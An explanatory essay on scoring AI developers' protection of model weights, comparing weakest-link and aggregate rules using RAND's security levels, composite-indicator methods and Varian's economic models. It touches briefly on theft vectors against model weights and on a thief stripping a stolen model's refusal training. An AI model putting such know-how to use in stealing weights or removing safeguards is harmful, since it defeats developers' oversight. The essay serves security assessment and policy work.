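# Scoring the protection of AI model weights by the worst gap or by the total of controls met

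## What is being scored when a developer's weight protection is rated?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. A large language model has billions of them, stored in files that run to terabytes for the largest models. These files sit mostly in data centers, though Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a conference talk on protecting weights, noted that some researchers still kept copies on their own laptops. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and let customers use the models only over the internet. A rating of weight protection measures how hard it would be for an outsider or a dishonest employee to steal a copy.

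Someone who steals a copy of a model's weights needs little else to use the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, a nonprofit American research organization, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimates that running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

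The developer also cannot undo a theft. Its filters, usage monitoring and account bans run on its own servers, so they don't apply to a copy on somebody else's machines. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests remains in the stolen weights, but as Thiergart pointed out, a thief can remove it. Developers who publish their weights on purpose likewise lose control at the moment of publication, as Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor whom CBS News quotes in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless". Theft has the same result, but the stolen model is usually more capable than those published openly.

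RAND lists at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the risks of general-purpose AI, finds no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Both can be right if some leaks are not thefts. The public record contains far too few cases to test a rating against, and it probably understates the problem, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. An assessor therefore cannot grade developers by how often thieves have succeeded, but can infer protection from controls, meaning security measures that a developer either has or lacks.

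### RAND's attackers, vectors and levels

RAND based its scheme on published literature and interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The scheme starts by sorting attackers into five grades of "operational capacity", from amateurs (OC1) to the most capable states (OC5). By definition, each grade has all the capacities of the grades below it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest level of protection, describes an OC5 operation as comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

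Attack vectors are the kinds of action that bring an attacker closer to the weights. RAND lists 38 in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, compromising credentials such as passwords, undermining the access control system, and bypassing the main security system, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. The other four are eavesdropping and other unusual access to data or networks, physical intrusion (up to and including military takeover), attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate. RAND counts a vector as successful if it directly helps the attacker toward the weights, even when further steps remain, and this criterion matters a good deal for the choice of scoring rule.

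Experts then scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each vector is for each grade of attacker against an average technology company. They rated eight vectors as likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5.

A system at one of the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, should likely thwart the attacker grade with the same number. RAND also gives a benchmark for each level, a list of the controls it estimates such a system needs at minimum. A control normally first appears at the lowest level whose attacker could use the attack vector it blocks. For example, insiders first count as attackers at SL3, so the insider threat program is added there. RAND then adjusted the lists in further rounds with its experts, partly to build in defense in depth, which means several layers of protection on the same path so that one failure does not expose the weights.

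| Level | Whom the system should thwart | Sample controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks (OC1) | Multifactor authentication; a log of access to sensitive assets |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate-effort or untargeted attempts (OC2) | Weights on servers only, never on local devices; mandatory external security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders (OC3) | A software interface that makes the weights hard to copy; an insider threat program |
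| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies (OC4) | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; hardware enclaves that shield the weights while the model runs |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network for stored weights; supervised access for everyone |

The lists are cumulative. From SL2 upward, each opens with the requirement that the organization has implemented every control of the levels below.

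"SL3" can thus name an outcome (this system would likely stop a crime syndicate) or a list (this developer has these controls). RAND defines the level by the outcome and offers the list as an estimate of what the outcome requires, warning that the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The estimate is also less certain for the higher levels. The experts largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2, but their opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the view that the SL3 list already suffices against every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. An assessor who ticks off controls is therefore checking whether the developer has them and assuming that they will achieve the outcome.

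### Who needs a single rating

Developers brought the levels into common use through their safety frameworks, which say what they will do as their models become more dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, finds weight security in 11 of the policies it covers. Google DeepMind's framework is the most explicit about RAND. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its recommendations of SL2 for models that give significant help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that automate that research. The SL4 recommendation comes with the condition that the whole field must adopt it. A footnote in the framework adds that Google DeepMind means RAND's security goals and principles,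 not the benchmark lists. The company has therefore promised an outcome but can choose its own controls, so outsiders have no agreed list to check.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026) covers both the company's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry, and provides for external review of the company's periodic Risk Reports. According to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the industry recommendation includes SL4 and protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

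An external reviewer or auditor needs a claim specific enough to be true or false. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for independent audits of leading developers, says its proposals depend partly on transparency rules that would get companies to make significant claims.

Regulators and customers base decisions on the rating. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven American security regimes, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and sketches three for AI. In the first, a government agency assigns developers to tiers by risk, inspects them, and can penalize them or suspend their operations. In the second, the federal government buys only from developers it has authorized at a high, medium or low tier. In the third, an industry body certifies firms and lists them in a public registry. An agency that wants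 to suspend a developer needs a threshold it can defend in a dispute, while a buyer comparing two developers might prefer a finer score, so one scoring rule may not serve both.

The tools for any of this are still immature. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field most needs, and protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies came seventh in importance. (Several of the authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells such audits, as the paper discloses.)

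### Two ways to turn controls into a rating

The assessor marks each control on the list as met or unmet, and some are nearly always unmet. The assessor then needs a method for combining the marks into one grade.

Under weakest-link scoring, the worst unmet control, or the worst category of controls, sets the whole rating, just as a car with failing brakes fails a safety inspection however good its tires and lights are. Under aggregate scoring, the assessor sums or averages the controls met, perhaps counting some more heavily than others. Strength in one area can then make up for weakness in another, as a strong mark in history makes up for a poor one in chemistry in a school average. The two sides disagree about whether to allow this, which is called compensation.

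The argument against letting strong controls make up for weak ones is that a thief chooses which route to take. RAND gives the example of a system with comprehensive security and one extra, less secure copy of the weights somewhere on the network. A thief would take the extra copy and avoid the guards, encryption and vetted staff around the main one, yet an average over all controls would give this developer nearly full marks. RAND explicitly says that investment against one category of attack does not compensate for gaps in another.

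But the benchmarks also include more basic controls, such as screen locks on idle computers at SL1 and careful disposal of printed paper at SL2. A strict weakest-link assessor would have to place a developer below SL1 for failing to enforce screen locks, no matter what other protections stood between an unlocked laptop and the weights. Engineers also design secure systems on the assumption that parts of them will fail. The benchmarks specify two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, which would make little sense if each layer had to be perfect. And an unmet control does not necessarily complete an attack path, the full sequence of steps needed to steal the weights, because a vector in RAND's sense may be only one of those steps.

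The two arguments are compatible. It remains unclear how often, at a real AI company, a single missing control leaves an attacker a clear path to the weights, and whether an outside assessor could tell such gaps from harmless ones. RAND's interviews give reason to doubt that an assessor could, because the experts agreed more about which controls belong on each list than about which of them matter most. That disagreement is a problem both for anyone weighting the controls in an average and for anyone choosing the few whose absence should by itself lead to a low rating.

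### Where developers stand now

Published estimates, all rough, put leading developers around SL3. The newest is in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an undated essay that discusses events of spring 2026. It rates the security of frontier AI companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3 but gives no method. A footnote adds that some companies have taken measures closer to SL4, citing Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026. That report describes an SL4 control that lets only approved programs run, and limits on how much data can leave the network. Anthropic enforces the data limits in the network, whereas SL4 calls for enforcing them in hardware.

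The same essay finds that recent blunders at Anthropic "demonstrate a low baseline security posture". It reports that in April 2026 a contractor's access let an unauthorized group use Mythos Preview, a model the company had released only to selected partners. The essay does not claim that the group reached the weights. Even so, Anthropic had a lapse in basic control over who may log in, despite having some SL4 controls and an approximate grade of SL3.

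Estimates from a year earlier were somewhat lower. In her talk of May 30, 2025, Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few had begun on SL4, and that some remained much further down. She presented this as her own estimate, since the companies publish no such figures. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an undated forum post, guesses that OpenAI is slightly above SL2. It calls Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 credible but unsupported, and finds xAI's claim that it can keep critical model information from a motivated non-state thief very implausible. The apparent rise from 2025 to 2026 may be real, but different people made these guesses, and nobody has shown that they used the same standard.

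There is more agreement about the top of the scale. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was not currently possible. Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, says in his essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the United States would still be "years away" from protecting its AI systems against hostile states if national security came to depend on it. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects that on the default path AI will be automating AI research before anyone achieves SL5. The March 2026 draft from its task force, by Thiergart and colleagues, aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 and starts with the requirements that take longest, such as buildings and chips. Some of the hardware does not exist yet in the form they want. For example, the makers of today's commercial AI chips do not include physical attacks among the threats they design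 against.

In their estimates for the disputed levels, SL2 to SL4, neither Thiergart's talk nor the 2026 essay explains whether a developer "at SL3" has every control on the SL3 list, has most of them, or only seems about as hard to steal from as a developer that does. An assessor would need to know which is meant.

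## How differently do the scoring rules rate the same developer?

The scoring rules can rank the same two developers in opposite orders. Suppose the lists for SL1 to SL4 contain 20, 30, 35 and 30 controls, and the two developers meet the following numbers of them. All the counts are invented, including the lengths of the lists.

| | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on the list | 20 | 30 | 35 | 30 | 115 |
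| Developer A meets | 20 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 70 |
| Developer B meets | 20 | 29 | 33 | 15 | 97 |

Developer B meets every SL2 control except tracking copies of the weights, so nobody at B can be sure how many copies exist or where they are. Otherwise B matches A at the two lower levels and meets many more controls than A at the two higher ones.

### The strict level and the share of controls met

The plainest form of weakest-link scoring is the strict level:

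Strict level = the highest k such that the developer meets every control at levels 1 to k

The strict rule suits the cumulative lists of Nevo and colleagues. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) also uses cumulative lists, for protecting techniques and know-how. Developer A meets all 50 controls of the first two levels but misses 15 at SL3, so its strict level is SL2. Developer B's strict level is SL1 because it does not track copies.

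The simplest aggregate rule is a proportion:

Share of controls met = controls met ÷ controls on the lists

A scores 70 of 115, or 61%, and B scores 97 of 115, or 84%, which reverses the ranking. Whether B's untracked copies should outweigh its lead of 27 controls depends on how likely a thief is to find such a copy and get past whatever protects it. Neither formula includes that probability.

The strict level discards a lot of information. A developer that met the 20 SL1 controls and nothing else would also be at SL1, with a share of only 17%. B is three controls short of SL3 and A is 15 short, which the grades don't show. But an assessor can explain B's grade in one sentence, by saying that B doesn't track copies of the weights. *An Explainable and Interpretable Composite Indicator Based on Decision Rules* (2025) argues that users should be able to understand how performance on individual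 criteria leads to the overall score. B's share of 84% is harder to explain, since B would get it with any 18 controls missing.

### Weights and caps

An assessor who dislikes both results might keep the sum but count some controls more heavily:

Weighted sum = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x is 1 if the developer meets a control and 0 if it doesn't, and the weights w add up to 1. If the weights are equal, the score is again the share of controls met.

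Weighting the controls is a clumsy way to express concern about one gap. If each level counts for a quarter of the score, B leads 85% to 64%. If basic controls count most (four points for each SL1 control, then three, two and one at successive levels), B still leads 92% to 78%. If every other control is worth one point, A leads only when copy tracking is worth more than 28 points.

An assessor who thinks copy tracking matters that much can say so more directly with a capped score:

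Capped score = the weighted sum or the lowest cap set off by a missing control, whichever is smaller

| Rule | Developer A | Developer B | Who ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict level | SL2 | SL1 | A |
| Share of controls met | 61% | 84% | B |
| Weighted sum, each level a quarter | 64% | 85% | B |
| Weighted sum, basic controls count most | 78% | 92% | B |
| Share, capped at 50% without copy tracking | 61% | 50% | A |
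| Share, capped at 70% without copy tracking | 61% | 70% | B |

The last two rows differ only in the cap, so the assessor's choice of 50% or 70% decides the ranking. A cap also requires a list of critical controls, which RAND's experts might not agree on. But the assessor would have far fewer judgments to defend than with 115 separate weights.

### From the average to the minimum

Assessors can also group controls into categories, such as physical security or insider threats, and score each category first. The weakest-link version is then:

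Category minimum = the lowest category score

The effect of grouping controls into categories depends on how the assessor scores each category. If each category gets its own strict level, the lowest of these is always the strict level of the whole list, so the grouping only helps show where the problem lies. If the assessor instead scores each category by the share of its controls that the developer meets, the rule is much more lenient. For example, if copy tracking belongs to a category of 20 controls and B meets the other 19, that category scores 95%, so the gap that held B at SL1 lowers the category's score by only 5 percentage points.

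Each category also has to include controls from different levels. If an assessor used the four levels as the categories, A's minimum would be zero, because A has no SL4 controls, and B's would be 50%. A's lack of advanced protection would count as its "weakest link", and B would rank higher.

A single formula connects the average with the minimum. da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index*, give the generalized mean of n scores x with weights w as:

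M_p = ((w₁x₁^p + w₂x₂^p + … + wₙxₙ^p) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ))^(1/p)

The number p controls how much high scores can make up for low ones. At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which for n equally weighted scores is the nth root of their product. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls toward minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. Low scores dominate at negative p because a negative power turns small numbers into large ones. At p = −1, a score of 0.3 enters the sum as 3.33 and a score of 0.9 as 1.11.

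The example developer has scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 in four equally weighted categories. The last two columns show what it would gain by raising one category score by 0.1.

| Rule | p | Score now | Weak category raised to 0.4 | One strong category raised to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Geometric mean | near 0 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
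| Minimum | minus infinity | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Under the average, the developer's score rises as much from perfecting a strong category as from repairing the weak one. As p falls, repairing the weak category raises the score more by comparison, and under the minimum it is the only change that raises the score at all.

A developer that scores 0.7 in every category has an M_p of 0.70 at any p. The uneven developer scores higher than this by the average (0.75) but lower by the geometric mean (0.68), and the order switches at about p = 0.2. An assessor who picks p is therefore deciding how much strength in other categories makes up for one weak category, with too few known thefts to guide the choice.

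Zeros are a further difficulty, because a zero in any one category makes the geometric mean zero. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied the generalized mean to the scores of AI models in ten areas of ability. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, so Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny floor value. GPT-5 then got 58% by the average, 16% by the geometric mean and 0 by the harmonic mean. The 16% depends largely on the floor, and a floor a hundred times higher would raise it to about 25%. An assessor of weight protection would face the same problem with any category in which a developer meets no controls.

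Fourati considers the minimum too crude for practical use, since it changes only when the worst score does, and proposes averaging M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24% under this method. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues test a simpler compromise, the midpoint between the average and the minimum, which would give the uneven developer described above a score of 0.53. Both methods avoid the extremes, but neither comes with a reason why theft risk should follow that particular blend.

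### What a weight means

Statisticians have faced these choices for years in building composite indicators such as the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combine many measurements into a single number. The standard guide is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It illustrates compensation with two imaginary countries, one scoring 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and the other scoring 6 on all four. Both countries average 6, but the first has a geometric mean of 2.14 and the second a geometric mean of 6.

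The handbook also notes that the weights in a weighted sum are exchange rates, although people usually assign a large weight to mean "this is important". If copy tracking has a weight of five and a screen lock a weight of one, then meeting five controls weighted like the screen lock fully makes up for untracked copies of the model weights. An assessor who gave copy tracking the larger weight to stress its importance may not have intended this. According to the OECD, weights can express importance only under rules that do not let one control make up for another.

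It is also unclear who should set the weights. One method gives each expert 100 points to distribute over the indicators, but the handbook recommends it for at most 10 to 12 indicators, because experts become inconsistent beyond that. Experts could divide points among RAND's nine categories of attack, but 115 controls would be too many. Another method, "benefit of the doubt", gives every country the weights that give it the highest score. Applied to developers without limits, it would not distinguish A from B, because A could put all its weight on SL1 and SL2, B could put all its weight on SL1, and both would score 100%. To prevent this, da Silva Vieira and colleagues would limit how far the weights can move, for instance by setting a lower bound for each.

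Even with well-chosen scoring weights, a weighted sum is valid only if the rate at which one control can replace another does not depend on the remaining controls, a condition economists call preferential independence. The protection of model weights probably violates this condition. Hardware limits on how fast data can leave a server are worth a great deal if every copy of the model weights sits behind them, but much less if a forgotten copy sits elsewhere. The OECD's example comes from ecology, where several acidifying pollutants together harm plants more than the sum of their separate effects would suggest. When the condition fails, the sum is biased, and the size and direction of the bias are hard to determine. *Monitoring multidimensional phenomena with a multicriteria composite performance interval approach* (2021) reports earlier work that similarly recommends a non-compensatory rule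 when this condition fails or when scoring weights are supposed to mean importance.

Some rules called non-compensatory would still rank B above A. Munda's *Non-Compensatory/Non-Linear Composite Indicators for Ranking Countries* develops a framework for such rules, and the handbook describes a version that compares countries in pairs. Each country receives the weights of the indicators on which it beats the other, plus half the weight of any ties. A large lead on one indicator counts no more than a narrow one, which limits how much it can make up for. But a developer either meets a control or doesn't, so every lead on a control is already the same size. B's margin over A in the pairwise comparison therefore equals its margin in the weighted sum, and B wins again.

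A pairwise method needs a veto to rule out this kind of compensation. A veto prevents a good overall result when the result on one criterion is unacceptable, much as a low cap does. When da Silva Vieira and colleagues tested methods on ten invented countries, they found the same weakness. One country had perfect environmental scores and zeros for life expectancy, education and income. A pairwise method without vetoes ranked it fifth, while most other methods ranked it between eighth and tenth.

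### One wrong mark

Even if the lists of controls were perfect, small assessment errors could easily make the strict level too low. Suppose a developer meets all 85 controls from SL1 to SL3, and a careful assessor has a 1% chance of wrongly marking any one of them unmet. The assessor confirms SL3 only if all 85 marks are right. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.99^85, or about 43%, so the assessor would have about a 57% chance of grading the developer too low.

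The more controls a level has, the less likely the assessor is to confirm it correctly. At the same error rate, the assessor would confirm SL1 (20 controls) for 82% of developers that truly meet it, but SL4 (115 controls) for only 31%. If errors come in clusters, for example because one missing document affects ten marks, the chance of confirming the level is higher than these figures.

Wrongly crediting a developer with a control raises its grade less often. B would rise to SL2 only if the assessor made that mistake on copy tracking, and A would need 15 such mistakes to reach SL3. Random errors therefore mostly lower grades under the strict level. A regulator that fears overrating more than underrating might accept this, but a developer that loses a government contract over one wrong mark would surely dispute it.

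The share of controls met is much steadier. For the developer with all 85 controls, the same errors would produce an average score of 99%, with most scores within about a percentage point of that. But the share is steady because no single control changes it much, which is also why B's missing copy tracking lowered its score by less than one point.

Re-examining the failed controls removes most of the problem. On average, the assessor would wrongly fail fewer than one of the 85 controls, so a second look takes little work. If the second look has an independent 1% error rate, the chance of confirming SL3 rises from 43% to about 99%. A second look won't help if a control is worded so vaguely that two assessors would misread it in the same way.

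### Long lists, cheap controls and numbered levels

A sum also depends on how the list is divided into controls. Suppose copy tracking is split into five: an inventory of copies, a named owner for each, a log of new copies, regular searches for forgotten ones and proof of deletion. If A does all five and B none, A's share rises to 62% and B's falls to 82%, although neither company has changed anything. The strict levels stay the same, but the assessor has four more controls to mark correctly.

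The OECD handbook describes the same effect for groups of indicators. With equal weights, a group with more indicators counts for more. Equal weighting is therefore still a choice of weights, and whoever wrote the list made it, perhaps without noticing. In the example, SL3 accounts for 30% of the share and SL1 for 17%, only because the SL3 list is longer.

Overlapping indicators have a similar effect, because two that measure the same thing give it double weight. The handbook's example is an index of business readiness for the internet, which included the percentage of firms that used the internet and the percentage that had a website. The two were closely correlated (0.88 in 2003), but it was still debatable whether they measured one thing or two. The question is harder for security controls. Two controls against the same attack may be duplicates or independent layers of defense. Correlations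 between developers' marks don't show which, so an assessor has to look at how the controls work.

Developers could also exploit simple sums. Each of the 115 controls adds about 0.9 percentage points to the share, whether it is the careful disposal of printed paper or a hardware enclave around the weights. A developer that wants a better score will start with its cheapest missing controls, and A could catch up with B by adding the 27 cheapest. The strict level removes this incentive, but it doesn't necessarily lead developers to spend money on the most dangerous gap either. A needs all 15 missing SL3 controls to move up, however little some of them contribute, and gets no credit for the first 14.

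Averaging the levels treats the steps between them as equal, but SL1 to SL5 are ordered categories, and nothing in RAND's definitions makes the step from SL1 to SL2 equal to the step from SL3 to SL4. If one developer is at SL1 for insider threats and SL4 for physical security, and another is at SL3 for both, their averages are 2.5 and 3, so the second developer is ahead. If SL1 to SL4 are instead numbered 1, 2, 4 and 10, perhaps because the higher levels cost so much more, the averages are 5.5 and 4, and the first developer is ahead. The minimum puts the second developer ahead under any numbering that keeps the levels in order. The OECD sets a similar condition for sums in general, which is that the indicators must share a scale on which differences are comparable.

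### How far the rules disagree on real data

The choice of rule affects real rankings too. The OECD handbook ranked 23 countries on the Technology Achievement Index, a measure of how well countries create and use technology, by three methods with equal weights. South Korea came fifth by the weighted sum, ninth by pairwise comparison and sixteenth by the geometric mean. Its record was very uneven, with a patent figure about four times Finland's but an internet figure less than a fortieth of Finland's. Finland stayed in the top three under all three methods.

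The comparison by da Silva Vieira and colleagues shows a similar pattern across 13 methods. Three of their invented countries, which had fairly balanced scores, moved by at most two places between methods. Rankings differed most for countries with extreme shortfalls, but even a moderate imbalance could change the order near the top. A country with at least 0.94 on four measures and 0.43 on the fifth came second by the average and fourth by the minimum, while one with scores between 0.65 and 0.90 came third by the average and first by the minimum. The researchers designed the data to contain strong trade-offs, so the results are weak evidence of how often such reversals occur in practice. For developers, the frequency would depend on how uneven their security is, and the lapse at Anthropic described earlier suggests that it could be uneven.

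The OECD recommends testing any composite indicator by changing how it is built, for example by leaving out one indicator at a time or switching the method of aggregation, and publishing how much the results change. In the first of these tests, leaving out copy tracking raises B from SL1 to SL2, the same level as A. Leaving out any other single control changes neither developer's strict level, and no single omission changes either developer's share by as much as one percentage point. If the assessor published this test with B's strict level, a buyer would see that only copy tracking keeps B from SL2 and could ask B about it.

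## What do economic models say about when the weakest link decides security?

Whether one gap should outweigh many met controls depends on how separate protective efforts combine. Economists have studied a general version of this question since the 1980s in the theory of public goods, which are things that benefit a whole group no matter who pays for them, such as flood protection. The standard theory added up everyone's contributions. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer examined two other rules, called "weakest link", where the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets, and "best shot", where the largest does.

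In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks retells Hirshleifer's main example, about an imaginary low-lying island called Anarchia. Each islander builds a dyke along his own stretch of coast, and once the sea tops the lowest dyke, it floods the whole island. Building higher than the neighbors is therefore a waste. But an islander can't free ride either (enjoy the protection and leave the building to others), because if he builds nothing, his own land floods too. Theory predicts the least free riding when the lowest contribution sets everyone's protection (weakest link) and the most when the highest does (best shot). Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* that their experiments strongly confirm this.

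Brooks objects that an islander who distrusts his neighbor can also build a dyke along the boundary between them. If a square island is split in half, each owner's coast is as long as two sides of the square, and a dyke one side long would seal off his land from his neighbor's. The neighbor can rely on this inner dyke too, so together they build five side lengths, where four would protect the island as a whole. The total length rises by 25%, but the cautious owner no longer depends on the lowest dyke. Similarly, an AI developer that distrusts a supplier can pay to keep the weights out of that supplier's reach. Whether the weakest link decides security therefore depends partly on how the parties arrange their defenses.

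### Varian's three cases

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, a 2002 paper that appeared as a book chapter in 2004, applied Hirshleifer's rules to computer systems. Each party i chooses how much effort xᵢ to make, at a cost of cᵢ per unit, and receives a value vᵢ if the system works:

Expected payoff of party i = vᵢP(F) − cᵢxᵢ

P is the probability that the system works. It rises with F, but each extra unit of F adds less than the one before. F combines the efforts of the parties in one of three ways:

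| Case | F for two parties | Varian's picture |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | x₁ + x₂ | A city wall whose strength depends on the work of all its builders |
| Weakest link | the smaller of x₁ and x₂ | A wall of uneven height, where the lowest point matters |
| Best shot | the larger of x₁ and x₂ | Several walls, where only the highest matters |

A party adds effort until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in. If its own effort raises F one for one, it stops when vᵢP′(F) = cᵢ, where P′(F) is the rate at which the probability rises with F. A party with a higher benefit-cost ratio v/c therefore wants a higher F.

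Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI developer and its cloud provider each pay 1 per unit of effort, that the developer values success at 10 and the provider at 4, and that the probability of success is P(F) = 1 − e^(−F). P then rises with F at the rate e^(−F), which is also the probability of failure. Each party therefore stops adding effort when the probability of failure has fallen to c/v, its cost per unit of effort divided by the value it places on success. That is 10% for the developer, reached at an F of about 2.30, and 25% for the provider, reached at about 1.39.

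Under total effort, the developer makes all the effort. If the provider made an effort of 1.39, the developer would raise the total to 2.30, which makes the system 90% reliable. That is more reliability than the provider is willing to work for, so it cuts back and the developer makes up the difference, until the provider does nothing. Reliability stays at 90%. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither party gains by changing its own effort alone.

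When the weakest link decides security, effort beyond the other party's adds no security. The provider won't raise its effort above 1.39, the developer matches it, and reliability is 75%. Every lower common level of effort, including zero, is also an equilibrium, because neither party gains by raising its effort alone. Varian treats the highest equilibrium as the likely outcome because both parties prefer it, and Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, also places the outcome at the top of the shared range. This prediction assumes that the parties know a good deal about each other. When they don't know each other's costs, Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, find that even the best equilibrium is inefficient.

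Under best shot, Varian concludes that the party with the highest benefit-cost ratio works alone, which again gives 90% reliability. He leaves out a second equilibrium, in which the provider works alone and reliability is 75%. If the provider already supplies 1.39 units of effort, the developer gets 7.5 by doing nothing but only 6.7 by supplying 2.30 units, so it leaves the work to the provider.

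A planner who cared about both parties would demand more in every case:

| Case | Who works | Reliability when each party decides alone | Reliability that is best for both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Developer | 90% | 93% |
| Weakest link | Both equally | 75% at best | 86% |
| Best shot | Developer, or the provider alone | 90%, or 75% | 93% |

The planner chooses a lower level of security under weakest link because both parties have to pay for every improvement. The shortfall in that case (75% against 86%) comes entirely from the provider's lower stake. Moving to 86% would lower the provider's payoff by about 0.13 and raise the developer's by about 0.51, so the developer could compensate the provider and still gain. A developer can do this through a contract that pays for better security, as long as it can check the security it receives.

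These figures leave out losses to outsiders. If people other than the developer and provider would lose another 86 from a theft, the best reliability under weakest link rises from 86% to 98%, but the two parties would still choose 75% on their own. Regulators therefore have a reason to care about weight protection even where the companies are satisfied with the level they chose.

Varian also asks which legal rules would bring the parties to the best level. In the total-effort case, it is enough to fine the party with the cheapest effort an amount equal to the loss that a failure causes the others. In the weakest-link case, making a party pay for every failure doesn't generally work, so Varian uses a negligence rule, in which a court sets a standard of due care and a party below it pays for the other's losses if the system fails. With a standard at the 86% level, a provider that falls short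 risks owing the developer 10, so it prefers to meet the standard but has no reason to exceed it. RAND's benchmarks could serve as such a standard if an assessor applied them to each party separately.

### Does adding parties make a system weaker?

Adding parties helps under total effort and hurts under weakest link, provided that their costs or stakes differ. Suppose every party values success at 10 and has a unit cost drawn at random from between 1 and 5. Under total effort the party with the lowest cost sets the level, and under weakest link the party with the highest cost does. The average reliability is then:

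| Number of parties | Total effort | Weakest link, best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 77% | 63% |
| 10 | 86% | 54% |

If the parties are identical, the reliability they choose does not depend on how many there are. With a value of 10 and a cost of 1 for each party, reliability is 90% under both weakest link and total effort, whether there are two parties or ten. Under weakest link, 90% is also the best level for the group. Under total effort, the best level rises with the number of parties who benefit, reaching 99% for ten, so free riding does more harm as the group grows.

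The result for identical parties seems too optimistic for weight protection. In Varian's model, P depends only on the lowest effort, so ten links with equal effort are no more likely to fail than one. But a thief who can try ten suppliers, each of which would stop him 90% of the time, has a 65% chance of getting past at least one if the attempts are independent. Each additional supplier with access to the weights then adds risk, even if it is as careful as the rest.

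The order in which parties act also matters. Under total effort, if the developer in the example can commit first, it does nothing, knowing that the provider will then supply an effort of 1.39 for its own benefit, and reliability falls from 90% to 75%. Varian advises having the party with the lower benefit-cost ratio move first in such cases. Under weakest link, moving in turn helps because the first mover knows that the other will match its effort up to a certain level. The parties then reach 75% reliability and cannot settle at a lower level.

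### Who are the parties around a set of weights?

Varian had in mind teams of programmers and system administrators who decide for themselves how hard to work. The nearest equivalents for model weights are the developer's research teams, the cloud provider that runs the data centers, the suppliers of hardware and software, and contractors with access. They have different amounts to lose from a theft. The developer could lose much of its commercial lead, while the provider would lose some reputation and perhaps a customer. A component maker with thousands of customers might be barely affected.

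The supplier isn't necessarily the weakest link, because in the model that is the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. A large cloud provider can spread the cost of guards and security engineers over all its customers, so its ratio could easily be higher than that of a young AI company. Research teams may well have the lowest ratio, since they bear the daily inconvenience of strict controls while the company bears most of the loss from a theft. Thiergart's description of copies of weights on researchers' laptops fits this explanation, but it fits carelessness just as well.

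A company's management can order its employees to follow the rules, but customers can't order an independent supplier to. That weakens the case for treating a developer's teams as separate parties but doesn't remove it, because employees don't always comply. *Secure or Insure?*, by Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, cites a 2007 survey in which 35% of white-collar employees admitted to violating security policies. Its models assume that one individual decides for each organization, which poorly describes an AI company where researchers and the security team want different things.

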